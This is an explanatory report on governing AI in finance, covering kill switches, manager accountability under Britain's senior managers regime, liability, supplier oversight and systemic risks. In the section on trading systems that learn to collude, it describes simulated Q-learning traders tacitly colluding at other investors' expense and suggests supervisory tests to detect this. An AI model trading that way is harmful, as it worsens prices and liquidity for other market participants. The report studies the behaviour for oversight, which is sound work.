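Staff hesitate to use a kill switch partly because stopping a healthy system is expensive and they would have to explain it afterwards. Suppose a real fault costs $10 million a minute, roughly the rate of Knight's losses, and a needless halt costs $500,000 in lost business. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, waiting one more minute to be sure costs an average of 10*p* million dollars, and stopping now costs an average of 0.5(1 − *p*) million. Stopping is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 5%. A firm that does this calculation in advance can tell its staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, and promise not to punish them for false alarms.

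That rule is too simple for a system with open positions. Suppose a firm holds $100 million of shares and has sold $100 million of index futures, so that a fall in the market costs it almost nothing. An algorithm is closing both positions, and has bought back $60 million of the futures but sold only $20 million of the shares when someone uses the kill switch. The firm now has $80 million of shares and only $40 million of futures to offset them, so a 3% fall in the market would lose it $1.2 million. Stopping the algorithm was still right if it was faulty, but someone has to manage the positions it left open.

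A trading firm needs a second way to trade that does not depend on the system it has stopped, such as an account with another broker and an employee who knows how to use it. For milder problems, the firm can let the algorithm keep running but limit it to orders that reduce the firm's positions. Knight Capital could not have relied on its router for that, because the router was no longer tracking which orders were complete. If many firms stop trading at once, the market can run short of buyers, which is a problem for supervisors more than for any one firm.

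When a payment system stops, customers bear most of the harm. Suppose a bank has to turn off a faulty fraud detector. If it holds every payment until the detector works again, people miss their rent and employers cannot pay wages. If it lets everything through, it loses money to fraud. If the bank handles a million payments a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, at an average of $400 each, it would lose $200,000 a day at first, and more once criminals noticed.

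The bank can avoid both extremes by holding only as many payments as its staff can check. If it has 20 analysts who can each check 80 payments a day, it can hold the day's 1,600 largest payments and release the rest. It should work out beforehand the payment size above which it will hold payments, and update that threshold as payment volumes change, because nobody will have time during the failure.

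A firm that stops a system also needs people who can take over the work. For firms that depend on an outside supplier's AI, the FSB's draft mentions continuing the service manually as one possible exit plan. Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles 600 claims a day, each of which would take a person 20 minutes. Doing this by hand would take 25 people. If the insurer has kept only five, they can settle 120 claims a day, and after five days 2,400 claims will be waiting. The insurer could plan to handle urgent claims first and make part-payments on the others, but only if its remaining staff still know how to assess a claim.

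An insurer that uses an AI agent to settle claims can turn it off for a day every few months and have its staff settle claims by hand. The insurer would learn how many claims they can handle, and an experienced assessor could recheck a sample to find out how many they get wrong. If they settle 60 claims instead of the expected 120, the insurer needs to train or hire more people before it gives the agent any more of the work.

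## Holding managers, firms and technology suppliers responsible

When limits and switches fail and someone loses money, the law has to hold a person or company responsible. Mills reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Britain has a detailed method for tracing a firm's failure to a named manager.

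### From a firm's failure to a named manager

Parliament created the senior managers regime (SMCR) after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold particular executives responsible for banks' failures. Each firm divides responsibility for its business among its senior managers and records each person's share in a statement of responsibilities. Regulators approve senior managers before they start. For some roles, the FCA now proposes to rely on firms to notify it of appointments instead. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that this will let unsuitable people take those roles.

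No manager has to hold a separate responsibility for AI. Regulators considered creating one, but most feedback opposed it, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains. The manager responsible for retail lending is therefore also responsible for the AI used in lending, even if nobody has told her. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* advises firms to include AI duties in senior managers' statements of responsibilities, since nearly all of them will have some.

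To penalise a manager under the duty of responsibility, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule and that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned. It must also prove that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

There is no fixed list of "reasonable steps". Under its penalties manual, the FCA considers what a competent manager would have done in the same role with the information available at the time. It also considers whether the manager under review delegated to capable people, kept checking their work and acted on warnings.

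The penalties are public censure, a fine with no upper limit, restrictions on the manager's role, suspension and a ban from the industry. The FCA usually starts its calculation of an individual's fine from a share of their income, up to 40% for the most serious breaches. A manager who earns $300,000 and is fined at 20% would owe $60,000, or $42,000 with the 30% discount for settling early.

Regulators may expect a manager who relies on a supplier to make sure the supplier's assurances are checked, as a case at the British bank TSB shows. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had accepted the supplier's written assurance about its readiness without making sure that TSB checked it properly. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts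 an AI company's assurances without proper checks takes the same risk.

Suppose the electrician's bank operates in Britain and, every month for ten months, its model wrongly refuses 50 people who have two accounts. The FCA must first show that the bank committed a breach, such as failing to monitor outcomes as the Consumer Duty requires. It then reads the statements of responsibilities, which make the head of lending responsible for the model and the chief operating officer responsible for the payment-data feed. Each may blame the other. The FCA can pursue both, but the bank should have decided in advance who is responsible for faults that spread from one department to the other.

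The case against the head of lending depends on when she learned of the problem. Before launch, the validator warned her that the model was less accurate for people with uneven incomes. If she asked how many applicants this affected and ordered a follow-up, she may have a decent defence for the first 200 refusals. The 300 that followed would be much harder to defend if, after four months, the complaints team told her that nine of the 12 complaints it upheld came from people with two accounts, and she did nothing. By then she would have had a clear warning and the power to suspend the model.

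### Whether AI creates an accountability gap

No firm asked the Mills review to change the regime. According to the review, the regime should keep working well while AI assists or recommends and a person decides. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, and hardest when AI acts within limits and a person only monitors it, because a manager would then struggle to show that she had meaningful control. The review warns that the regulator may not be able to identify who was in fact responsible for what an AI system does.

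Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the problem already exists. Rundle complains that the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice do little to clarify what regulators expect.

Rundle is right that there is a gap in practice, and Mills is right that firms need guidance on reasonable steps more than they need a new regime. The existing regime already makes a named person responsible for every use of AI, but there is no settled view of what a competent manager would do with that responsibility, and the FCA has to prove that a manager fell short of that standard. Until that standard is settled, the FCA may lose its first case, or win it by punishing someone who could not have known what was required.

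DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, so there is still time to clarify managers' responsibilities. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A manager who never monitored a model could therefore claim to have followed common practice, and the FCA should state that this is no defence.

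### What a manager can be expected to know

Some in the industry argue that it is too harsh to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA responds that it is reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding. CMS, another law firm, understands the FCA's position to be that complexity does not excuse failures.

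Managers could not meet a standard that required them to know how a large neural network reaches each answer, since its developers don't know that either. Charlotte Hill of Charles Russell Speechlys (2026) sees a strong case for allocating AI accountability more clearly, but says this is different from requiring one person to understand every technical detail. The consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to perform every activity themselves. For example, a head of lending has always been accountable for loan officers' decisions without being able to inspect their thinking.

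However, 200 loan officers make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice some of them. A model makes the same mistake for everyone in the same situation. A manager can therefore know little about how the model calculates a score, but she needs to know which customers it gets wrong. She should be able to answer four questions without calling the supplier:

- What can the system do without a person's approval?
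- What information does it lack, and which customers does that affect?
- Who tested it, on which customers, and what did they find?
- What result would make the bank switch it off, and who can do that?

The head of lending would have learned about the missing accounts by asking the second question, which takes no mathematics to answer. If nobody at the bank or the supplier can answer these questions, the reasonable step is to restrict the system or not use it.

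### Naming someone who cannot prevent the harm

A bank can satisfy the regime on paper by naming a manager who has no real control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. People in compliance roles already complain of this. A speaker quoted in Comsure's *End Personal Liability for Compliance Chiefs and MLROs* says it is "not realistic" to hold the money-laundering reporting officer of a "Mega Bank" responsible for everything under that title. The problem is real, although the people complaining have an interest in limiting their own liability.

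Making a manager responsible for a model she can't fix is unfair and makes harm more likely. She can still protect herself, for instance by writing memos and adding approval steps that nobody has time to carry out properly. Capable people will avoid the job, and the bank's real decision-makers will worry less because someone else is formally responsible.

A bank can test whether its head of lending has control of a model by asking her to suspend it on an ordinary working day. If she needs the consent of three committees and the supplier takes two weeks to respond, she doesn't have control. Along with her statement of responsibilities, she should have the power to stop the model, refuse an update and see complaints directly, and a budget for repairs. If she asks for $200,000 to fix the data feed and the board refuses, the minutes should record who refused, so that the board is accountable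 for the consequences.

### Who should pay when a system causes harm

Fining a manager does not compensate refused applicants. Other rules make the firm pay compensation, and their effect depends heavily on how many harmed customers receive it.

Suppose it would cost the bank $200,000 a year to check for second accounts. Without the check, it wrongly refuses 500 people a year, and each loses $1,000, perhaps because another lender charges more. The bank itself forgoes $150,000 in profit. If it cares only about money, it will pay for the check when

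150,000 + 500,000*q* > 200,000

where *q* is the share of the customers' losses that it expects to repay. The check is worthwhile for the bank only if *q* is above 10%. If customers have to discover the fault themselves, perhaps 5% will complain, and the bank saves money by leaving the fault alone. If the FCA makes the bank find and repay all 500, fixing the feed is clearly cheaper. A fine could also tip the balance, but if the FCA has only a 20% chance of catching the bank each year, the fine would have to exceed $250,000.

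Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. This suits tasks with a clear right answer, such as sending a payment to the correct account, but not forecasts. If a model correctly gives 100 refused loan applicants a 14% chance of default, 86 of them would have repaid, and a bank that had to compensate all 86 could hardly refuse anyone. It would work better to make the bank strictly liable only for refusals caused by false or missing facts in its own records.

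Britain has something close to strict liability for one type of fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives receiving banks a direct reason to look for fraudsters' accounts, but banks may also delay more genuine payments. The EU is extending strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. But the new law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a refused borrower's purely financial loss.

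| Rule | What it encourages | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Manager pays if she failed to take reasonable steps | Asking questions and acting on warnings, but also defensive paperwork | Customers' losses; faults that no competent manager would have found |
| Firm pays if it was at fault | Meeting recognised standards of testing and monitoring | Harm that occurs despite proper care, or where fault is hard to prove |
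| Firm pays regardless of fault | Reducing harm by any means, including withdrawing the service | Customers who never learn that they have a claim |
| Firm must find and compensate everyone affected | Looking for errors early, while few people are affected | Losses that are hard to value; firms that cannot pay |

The most useful combination for AI lending is to compensate everyone affected and penalise managers who ignore warnings. Compensation gives the bank a financial reason to look for errors, but a bank that expects to grow fast may be willing to pay for its mistakes, so personal penalties still matter. Mills argues that personal accountability could stop firms from treating sanctions as another cost, and FCA rules forbid firms from paying an employee's fine.

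### Suppliers of models and cloud services

Banks increasingly answer for systems that other companies built. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems in the 2026 survey. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024, though the size of the increase is uncertain because the two surveys had different respondents. About a third of firms named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. Albu reports that the FCA holds the bank and its senior managers responsible whether a system was built in-house or by a supplier.

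The bank can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but contracts often cap what the supplier owes. Suppose the bank pays $120,000 a year for its scoring model and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. If the bank has to pay its customers $500,000, it must cover at least $380,000 itself.

Contract terms that help the bank prevent harm are therefore worth more to it than a claim for damages. The supplier should give notice before it changes the model, let the bank test the new version, name its subcontractors and help the bank move to a competitor if necessary. It should also tell the bank about faults that other customers have found. If another lender had already reported missing accounts, a warning from the supplier could have spared hundreds of applicants. A small bank will struggle to get such terms from a large AI company, which can decline its business.

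The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, strengthens banks' position by requiring financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to include exit plans and rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank that lacks the expertise to use those rights can share an audit with other banks. But a bank can't find out why a language model misreads some bank statements by inspecting a data centre.

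The EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to describe the models' capabilities and limitations to the firms that build on them. This documentation might warn that a model is unreliable with scanned tables, so a bank using the model would know to test it on them. But the developer can't provide the error rate for the bank's own customers, because it has never seen their files.

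DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although many firms use their models through the listed cloud businesses. The authorities can inspect a listed supplier and make recommendations. If it refuses to cooperate, they can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of $365 billion a year, that is up to $10 million a day. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a supplier that leaves serious risks unaddressed.

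Britain's equivalent is the critical third parties regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee its services to financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated a single company. Designation wouldn't relieve a bank of its own duties, as Mills makes clear.

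Both regimes are mainly about outages, cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers, which can threaten many firms at once. A scoring model that runs without interruption but wrongly refuses self-employed people would probably not prompt action under either regime. Only the bank and its conduct supervisor are likely to look for that kind of error.

### Whether audits of AI companies would help banks

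Banks may soon have another source of evidence about their suppliers. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

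Shared audits of AI suppliers could save banks much duplicated work. Banks already accept shared audit reports on the security of cloud services, because thousands of customers cannot each send inspectors. An auditor could confirm that an AI supplier tests new versions before release, warns customers about changes, keeps each customer's data separate and records incidents. A bank could use those findings to decide whether to trust the supplier's notices of changes and how often to repeat its own tests.

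A usable report would have to name the model versions and the period it covers, describe the tests and list the failures. An annual report on a model that changes every two months would be out of date for most of the year. Banks and their supervisors would also need to read the full report, in confidence if necessary, because a one-page summary saying the controls are adequate would be little better than the assurance Abarca relied on. Banks have further reason to want the details because the AI companies will presumably pay the auditors and can drop a voluntary commitment.

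Even after a thorough audit, the bank would still have to do most of its own testing. An auditor who examines how a company guards against misuse of its model has no reason to check how well the model analyzes an electrician's bank statements.

### Consumer agents outside the regulatory perimeter

A customer can also use her own AI agent, built by a company with no financial licence or contract with her bank. Whether that company needs a licence depends on what the agent does. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation.

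Suppose the electrician asks a general-purpose assistant about van loans. If the assistant only explains how the loans work, its maker probably needs no licence. If it introduces her to a lender, the maker may be acting as a credit broker. If it pays the instalments from her account, the maker may be providing a payment service. An update could add these functions overnight, and the FCA expects some products to need authorisation as they develop.

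Mills recommends that the FCA review the use of general-purpose AI tools for personal finance within three to six months of the July report, or by January 2027. The review would examine harm to consumers and how well the existing legal tests fit a continuous conversation. The FCA could then issue guidance, keep the regulatory perimeter as it is, or ask the government to change it. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek broader powers, including direct use of the designated activities regime, which can apply rules to a specific activity without requiring a full licence.

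That regime looks like the best fit for a company whose agent only pays household bills. Rules could require the company to respect spending limits, keep records and correct mistakes, without making it meet every standard set for a bank. They would do less to limit how the company influences customers' choices. An assistant that lists one lender first because the lender pays for the position can cost the electrician money without touching her account. Mills mentions paid placement as one way that activity resembling regulated business could become established outside the regulatory perimeter, and the review should treat it as a priority.

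Liability also affects whether agents will be useful. Mills expects that if a bank can't tell who would bear a loss caused by an outside agent, it will ask the customer to confirm every step. The bank can't easily check the agent's authority either, because Britain has no register of companies that operate agents and no standard way for customers to delegate financial decisions to an agent. Mills recommends developing standards through open finance, the FCA's project for letting customers share financial data between firms, but agents may spread before the standards are ready.

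A recorded mandate, stating what the agent may do and for how long, would make it possible to divide losses sensibly. Suppose the mandate limits the electrician's agent to $200 a day and three named suppliers, and her bank has a copy. If the bank still lets through the $4,000 payment to the van dealer, it should bear the loss, because it could have refused. If the agent orders $180 of the wrong cable from a named supplier, the agent's maker should pay. If the agent orders what she asked for and she changes her mind, she should bear the cost, unless she has a right to return the goods.

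The electrician would still need a way to collect if the maker is abroad or has no money. British payment law already covers a similar problem. When a licensed outside company starts a payment that the customer did not authorise, the bank must normally refund the customer first. It can then recover the money from that company, which must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. If this arrangement were extended to agents, the electrician would have her money back while the two companies and their lawyers settled who was at fault.

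## Supervising risks that spread across firms

Refunds and lawsuits work when someone can trace a loss to a particular company. In a market crash that may be impossible, because every firm involved may have acted sensibly.

Suppose ten trading firms own the same shares, and each has a system that sells some of them when the price falls. For every 1% fall, each firm's selling pushes the price down another 0.09%. A firm that tests its system alone finds that a 1% fall grows to about 1.1%, which its risk managers can reasonably accept. But when all ten sell, a 1% fall causes another 0.9%, which causes another 0.81%, and so on until the price is down 10%. Each firm's test was correct, but it could not reveal this risk because the risk depended on the other nine firms' systems.

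AI can expose a market to failures that spread across firms. Firms may use similar models that make the same mistake. Trading systems may learn to stop competing with each other. Many firms may depend on one supplier. AI agents may also trigger reactions in one another faster than people can intervene.

### Similar models acting alike

Suppose 20 funds each have a model that wrongly decides to sell on 5% of days. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least ten funds wrongly sell on the same day is about one in 90 million. If ten of the funds use the same model, the chance is at least 5%, or about one trading day a month. Each fund's own records would look the same in both cases.

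In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models follow the crowd when trading. They used a laboratory game, previously run with people, in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to trade. The models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had. But they could be led to follow the crowd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following was the profitable choice.

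The result is reassuring about traders copying each other, but it provides little evidence about the risk from traders using similar models and information. Traders in the game received separate hints, whereas funds that feed the same news into the same model in effect receive the same hint. Those funds could all sell at once without looking at each other's trades. To test this, researchers would have to vary how many traders share a model and a source of news.

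The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. It cites an early study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages are useful to researchers because they cut off all users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the market. The study suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, but not that it makes them trade alike.

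### Trading systems that learn to collude

Traders who compete less can make more money at other investors' expense. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four units, the price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a unit, or $16. If both hold back and buy three, the price rises by only $6, and each earns $6 a unit, or $18. But a trader who expects the other to buy three can buy four and a half and earn $20.25, leaving the other with $13.50. Both will keep holding back only if something discourages them from buying more.

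Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more complex version of this market, with other investors trading at random and a market maker setting prices. Their two informed traders were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run value of every order size in every situation. A situation was defined by the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updated one of them:

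new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs began by trying orders at random and gradually settled on those with the highest estimates. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

In 1,000 runs with little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, which was about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. In the simple example, each trader would earn $17.50 instead of $16. The programs had learned to hold back after small or moderate price moves and to trade aggressively after larger ones. A program that bought too much would move the price and set off a period of lower profits for both.

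With heavy random trading, neither program could tell from the price whether the other had held back, so neither could police the other. They still held back because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". For example, a program might estimate the value of a large order at 100 and a small one at 97. An unlucky result of −400 lowers the estimate for the large order to 95, so the program switches to small orders and may never try enough large ones to correct the estimate. A lucky result of 600 raises the estimate to 105, but the program then keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Both ways of earning higher profits left the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

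Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement or intent. Brown has a point about the word, and the distinction matters legally. As Dou and colleagues acknowledge, antitrust authorities look for communication or shared intent, so they might be unable to punish either firm. But other investors get worse prices with or without an agreement, which gives supervisors a reason to look for the behaviour and ask firms to change their systems.

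The simulations cannot show how often this happens in real markets. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during American market hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Firms can shorten this time by training their systems in simulated markets, and newer methods learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes work by Frick (2026) in which one such method reached prices above the competitive level after much less training than Q-learning needs, although this was in a market for goods.

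The main simulation also had only two informed traders, which used the same learning method and had exact information about the asset's value. Adding traders reduced the collusion. Real markets have many traders who disagree about what assets are worth and keep changing their software, which probably makes stable collusion harder. The risk looks greatest in thinly traded assets where a few firms with similar systems do most of the informed trading.

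Supervisors could adapt a test by Dou and colleagues, who disturbed the price after the programs had settled and watched the response. A supervisor could ask a firm to run its system against a copy of itself, disturb the price and check for a burst of aggressive trading. This would not detect the learning error, which involves no retaliation. To find the error, the firm could force the system to place large orders more often in a simulation and see whether they earn more than the system had estimated.

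### Shared suppliers and the Mythos shock

Contracts and the designation of critical suppliers help only if someone knows which suppliers many firms share. Suppose three lenders buy their scoring from three companies, and all three companies use the same language model to read bank statements. The lenders' inventories list different suppliers. If an update makes the model misread statements from one bank, all three lenders could wrongly refuse a loan to the same customer of that bank. A supervisor could find the connection by combining the inventories and asking each scoring company what it depends on.

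A shock can also reach firms that have never used the product that caused it. Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in spring 2026, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Banks run much of the same software, so a flaw at one bank probably exists at many others. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, warn that Mythos-type techniques could let many more people exploit such flaws.

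Anthropic at first gave only a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the risk. On 25 May, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, warned that AI could increase the speed, scope and scale of existing attack techniques, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). IOSCO urged firms to find and repair weaknesses promptly, and began examining how its own work should reflect the need for more continuous checks. Its statement did not mention Mythos.

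Officials were right to warn firms quickly, since new rules would have taken too long. But when all firms rush to install the same patch, a faulty one can disable them all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. Supervisors could ask a few firms to install an important patch first and the rest to follow some hours later, unless attackers are already using the flaw. A bank can test a patch on its own machines, but it can't arrange for its competitors to wait.

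Limited access to the new model creates another problem that only authorities are in a position to solve. A small lender without access has to rely on its software suppliers to find the flaws. Supervisors should make sure that warnings reach such lenders, because an attacker who cannot get into a large bank directly may go through a smaller firm connected to it.

### Agents that react to each other

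In the example of the ten trading firms, the speed of each round of selling determines whether people can help. If a round takes an hour, the price takes about three trading days to fall by 9%, which leaves time to find buyers. If a round takes a second, the same fall takes about 20 seconds. Exchanges can halt trading in shares automatically, but many other markets have no automatic halts.

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada develop this argument in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. When a crisis threatens, a bank can either keep lending and holding its assets, or sell them and hoard cash. If others are going to sell, the bank does better to sell first. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to decide very quickly and often to make the same choice, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.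 They also expect AI to make ordinary times calmer, which could hide the danger.

No crisis has tested this theory yet. It is most convincing for markets where software already acts alone. A bank that needs its board's consent to sell a portfolio of loans will still take days, even if an AI recommends the sale within a second.

Agents acting for consumers could also speed up withdrawals. Mills suggests that they could keep money moving between accounts. If 200,000 customers of one bank each had $10,000 there and their agents reacted to the same rumour, the bank could lose $2 billion in minutes. Even without such agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023.

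AI agents that are each cautious can still cause problems together. Fernández and colleagues describe an experiment by the Bank of Canada and the Bank for International Settlements in which a general-purpose ChatGPT model managed cash in simulated payment scenarios. Faced with sudden shortages and competing priorities, it kept money in reserve while limiting delays, as a prudent cash manager would. But if two banks owe each other $100 million, and each has an agent that waits for the other's payment before sending its own, neither bank will pay. Researchers could test for this problem by running the same scenarios with an agent at every bank.

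### What supervisors can collect

Supervisors collect too little data to spot most of these problems. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Few collected data on market correlations. Some firms described a model they had bought and then modified as a third-party model, while others called it internally developed, so a count of firms that depend on a supplier could be much too low.

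The FSB's suggested indicators include:

- how many firms use each popular model or source of training data, and how much autonomy they give it
- how many critical services depend on one supplier or a group of connected suppliers
- how many systemically important firms rely on outside AI for critical operations
- notifications of serious incidents at AI suppliers
- the cost and performance of competing services, as a guide to how easily firms could switch.

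The FSB lists only proxies for the risk that AI makes firms' trades move together, because direct measures, such as stress test results or measures of how AI models interact, are not yet available. A count of firms using one model would show where to look for correlated mistakes, but ten firms that use the same model for different tasks may have little in common. Recording the task and the amount of money involved would make the count much more useful.

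Combining data from many firms can reveal faults that each firm would dismiss as chance. Suppose 40 lenders use the same model, each makes 1,000 decisions a month, and the usual error rate is 2%. An update raises it to 2.5%. A typical lender then finds 25 errors a month instead of 20, but chance alone would produce 25 or more in about 15% of months, so the lender has little reason to investigate. Together, the lenders find 1,000 errors instead of 800. Chance would almost never produce an increase that large, but a recession or a change in the mix of applicants could, so the supervisor should compare these lenders with others that use a different model. It can do this only if it knows which lenders use which model, and if lenders report their errors even when the number looks normal.

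Ordinary incident reporting would miss this case because no single lender has had a serious incident. Supervisors could therefore ask for both prompt notice of serious failures and regular counts of smaller errors.

IOSCO published a non-binding toolkit for examiners on the same day as its warning about cyber attacks. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), it offers questions in four areas: governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) adds that the toolkit calls for AI inventories, logs of AI outputs and plans for AI outages.

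All four areas of IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) concern arrangements inside a single firm. An examiner who asked every question at each of the ten trading firms could still miss the 10% fall. The toolkit would help more if supervisors asked for the answers in a common format and compared them across firms. It notes that only a few authorities reported using real-time monitoring, and suggests that sharing information across borders could reduce the cost.

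The OECD report of January 2026 helps explain why progress is slow. PayTechLaw's *AI in the Financial Sector* summarises the report's survey of supervisors, which found that they often understand an AI system less well than the firm or its supplier. Many of their methods were designed for software that always gives the same output for the same input. Risks can also arise while a supplier is training a model, when a financial supervisor has no direct way to intervene. The OECD favours more expertise and better tools for supervisors, and clearer guidance on existing rules, rather than comprehensive new regulation. That fits these examples, since another rule for each firm would not show supervisors how the firms affect one another.

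### Stress tests and emergency plans

A supervisor can look for chain reactions by running a stress test in rounds. It tells each of the ten trading firms that the price has fallen by 1% and asks how much its system would sell. It then adds up the answers, estimates the new price and asks again. After a few rounds, the supervisor would see that the combined selling shrinks very slowly, which none of the firms could have seen. Firms would have to run their actual systems in a test environment, because a manager might guess wrongly what the system would do. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests in Britain.

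The weak point of such a test is the estimate of the new price. In the example, if each firm's selling moves the price by 0.05% instead of 0.09%, a 1% fall grows to only 2%. Supervisors should try a range of estimates to find where the fall becomes dangerous. They should also vary the scenario, since firms that know it in advance can tune their systems to pass.

Stress tests can cover suppliers too. Suppose 12 banks use the same AI company and each has a plan to switch to a competitor within a week. Each plan looks sound on its own, but all 12 name the same competitor, which can take on only three new customers of that size. The supervisor could ask the competitor to confirm its capacity, and then require some banks to choose another supplier or prepare to do the work by hand. The supervisor should be more reluctant to make banks use different models in normal times, because although variety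 reduces shared mistakes, a bank that has to use a less accurate model will make more mistakes of its own.

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to prepare for crises that unfold too fast for committees to respond. They propose that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them to those of private firms, partly to test how the firms' systems would respond to a shock or a public intervention. They also propose emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. Automatic lending would arrive in time, but firms that know the conditions may take more risk or even try to trigger them. A central bank could limit this by capping the automatic amount, charging a high rate and leaving larger loans to its officials.

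| Problem | Evidence to collect | What a supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models | Which firms use which model, for what, and with how much autonomy | Run stress tests in rounds and ask firms to reduce combined selling |
| Learned collusion | Responses to a disturbed price; profits compared with a competitive market | Ask firms to retrain or restrict the system |
| Shared suppliers | Suppliers' own suppliers; serious incidents and small errors | Compare exit plans and stagger updates |
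| Rapid reactions | Frequent data on orders, payments and withdrawals | Prepare automatic halts and capped emergency lending |

### Supervisors' own AI

Much of this work involves more data than people can read, so supervisors need AI too. Fernández and colleagues report that 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed generative AI, compared with 2% of supervisory authorities. Another 16% of authorities had limited deployments, and 16% were running pilots. In a survey of 148 supervisors, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models.

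The size of this gap is less certain than it appears, because the figures come from different surveys with different questions, and 2% of 148 authorities is only three. One of the organisations behind the article also owns a technology platform for governments, so it benefits if supervisors feel they are behind. Older kinds of AI are more common. The platform lists 390 supervisory tools, 304 of which involve AI, and 61% of those are in use. Supervisors also don't need to match banks' spending on chatbots, so the share of authorities without a chatbot is less worrying than the share that cannot assess a bank's model.

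Some tools appear to save a lot of time. Italy's securities regulator uses one to look for misleading environmental claims in bond documents, cutting an analysis from four hours to ten minutes. A central bank interviewed for the article has an agent that identifies risks at supervised firms and suggests next steps to analysts, cutting a review from a week to less than a day. Neither figure measures accuracy, and a faster review could be worse than the old one if it misses more problems.

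Mills recommends that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model". Agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and look for patterns across firms in near real time. Firms' agents might eventually exchange information directly with the FCA's. On the review's autonomy spectrum, the FCA's AI could advise people or prepare actions for them to approve. People would keep the key decisions, including whether to intervene or take enforcement action, rather than merely observe the AI.

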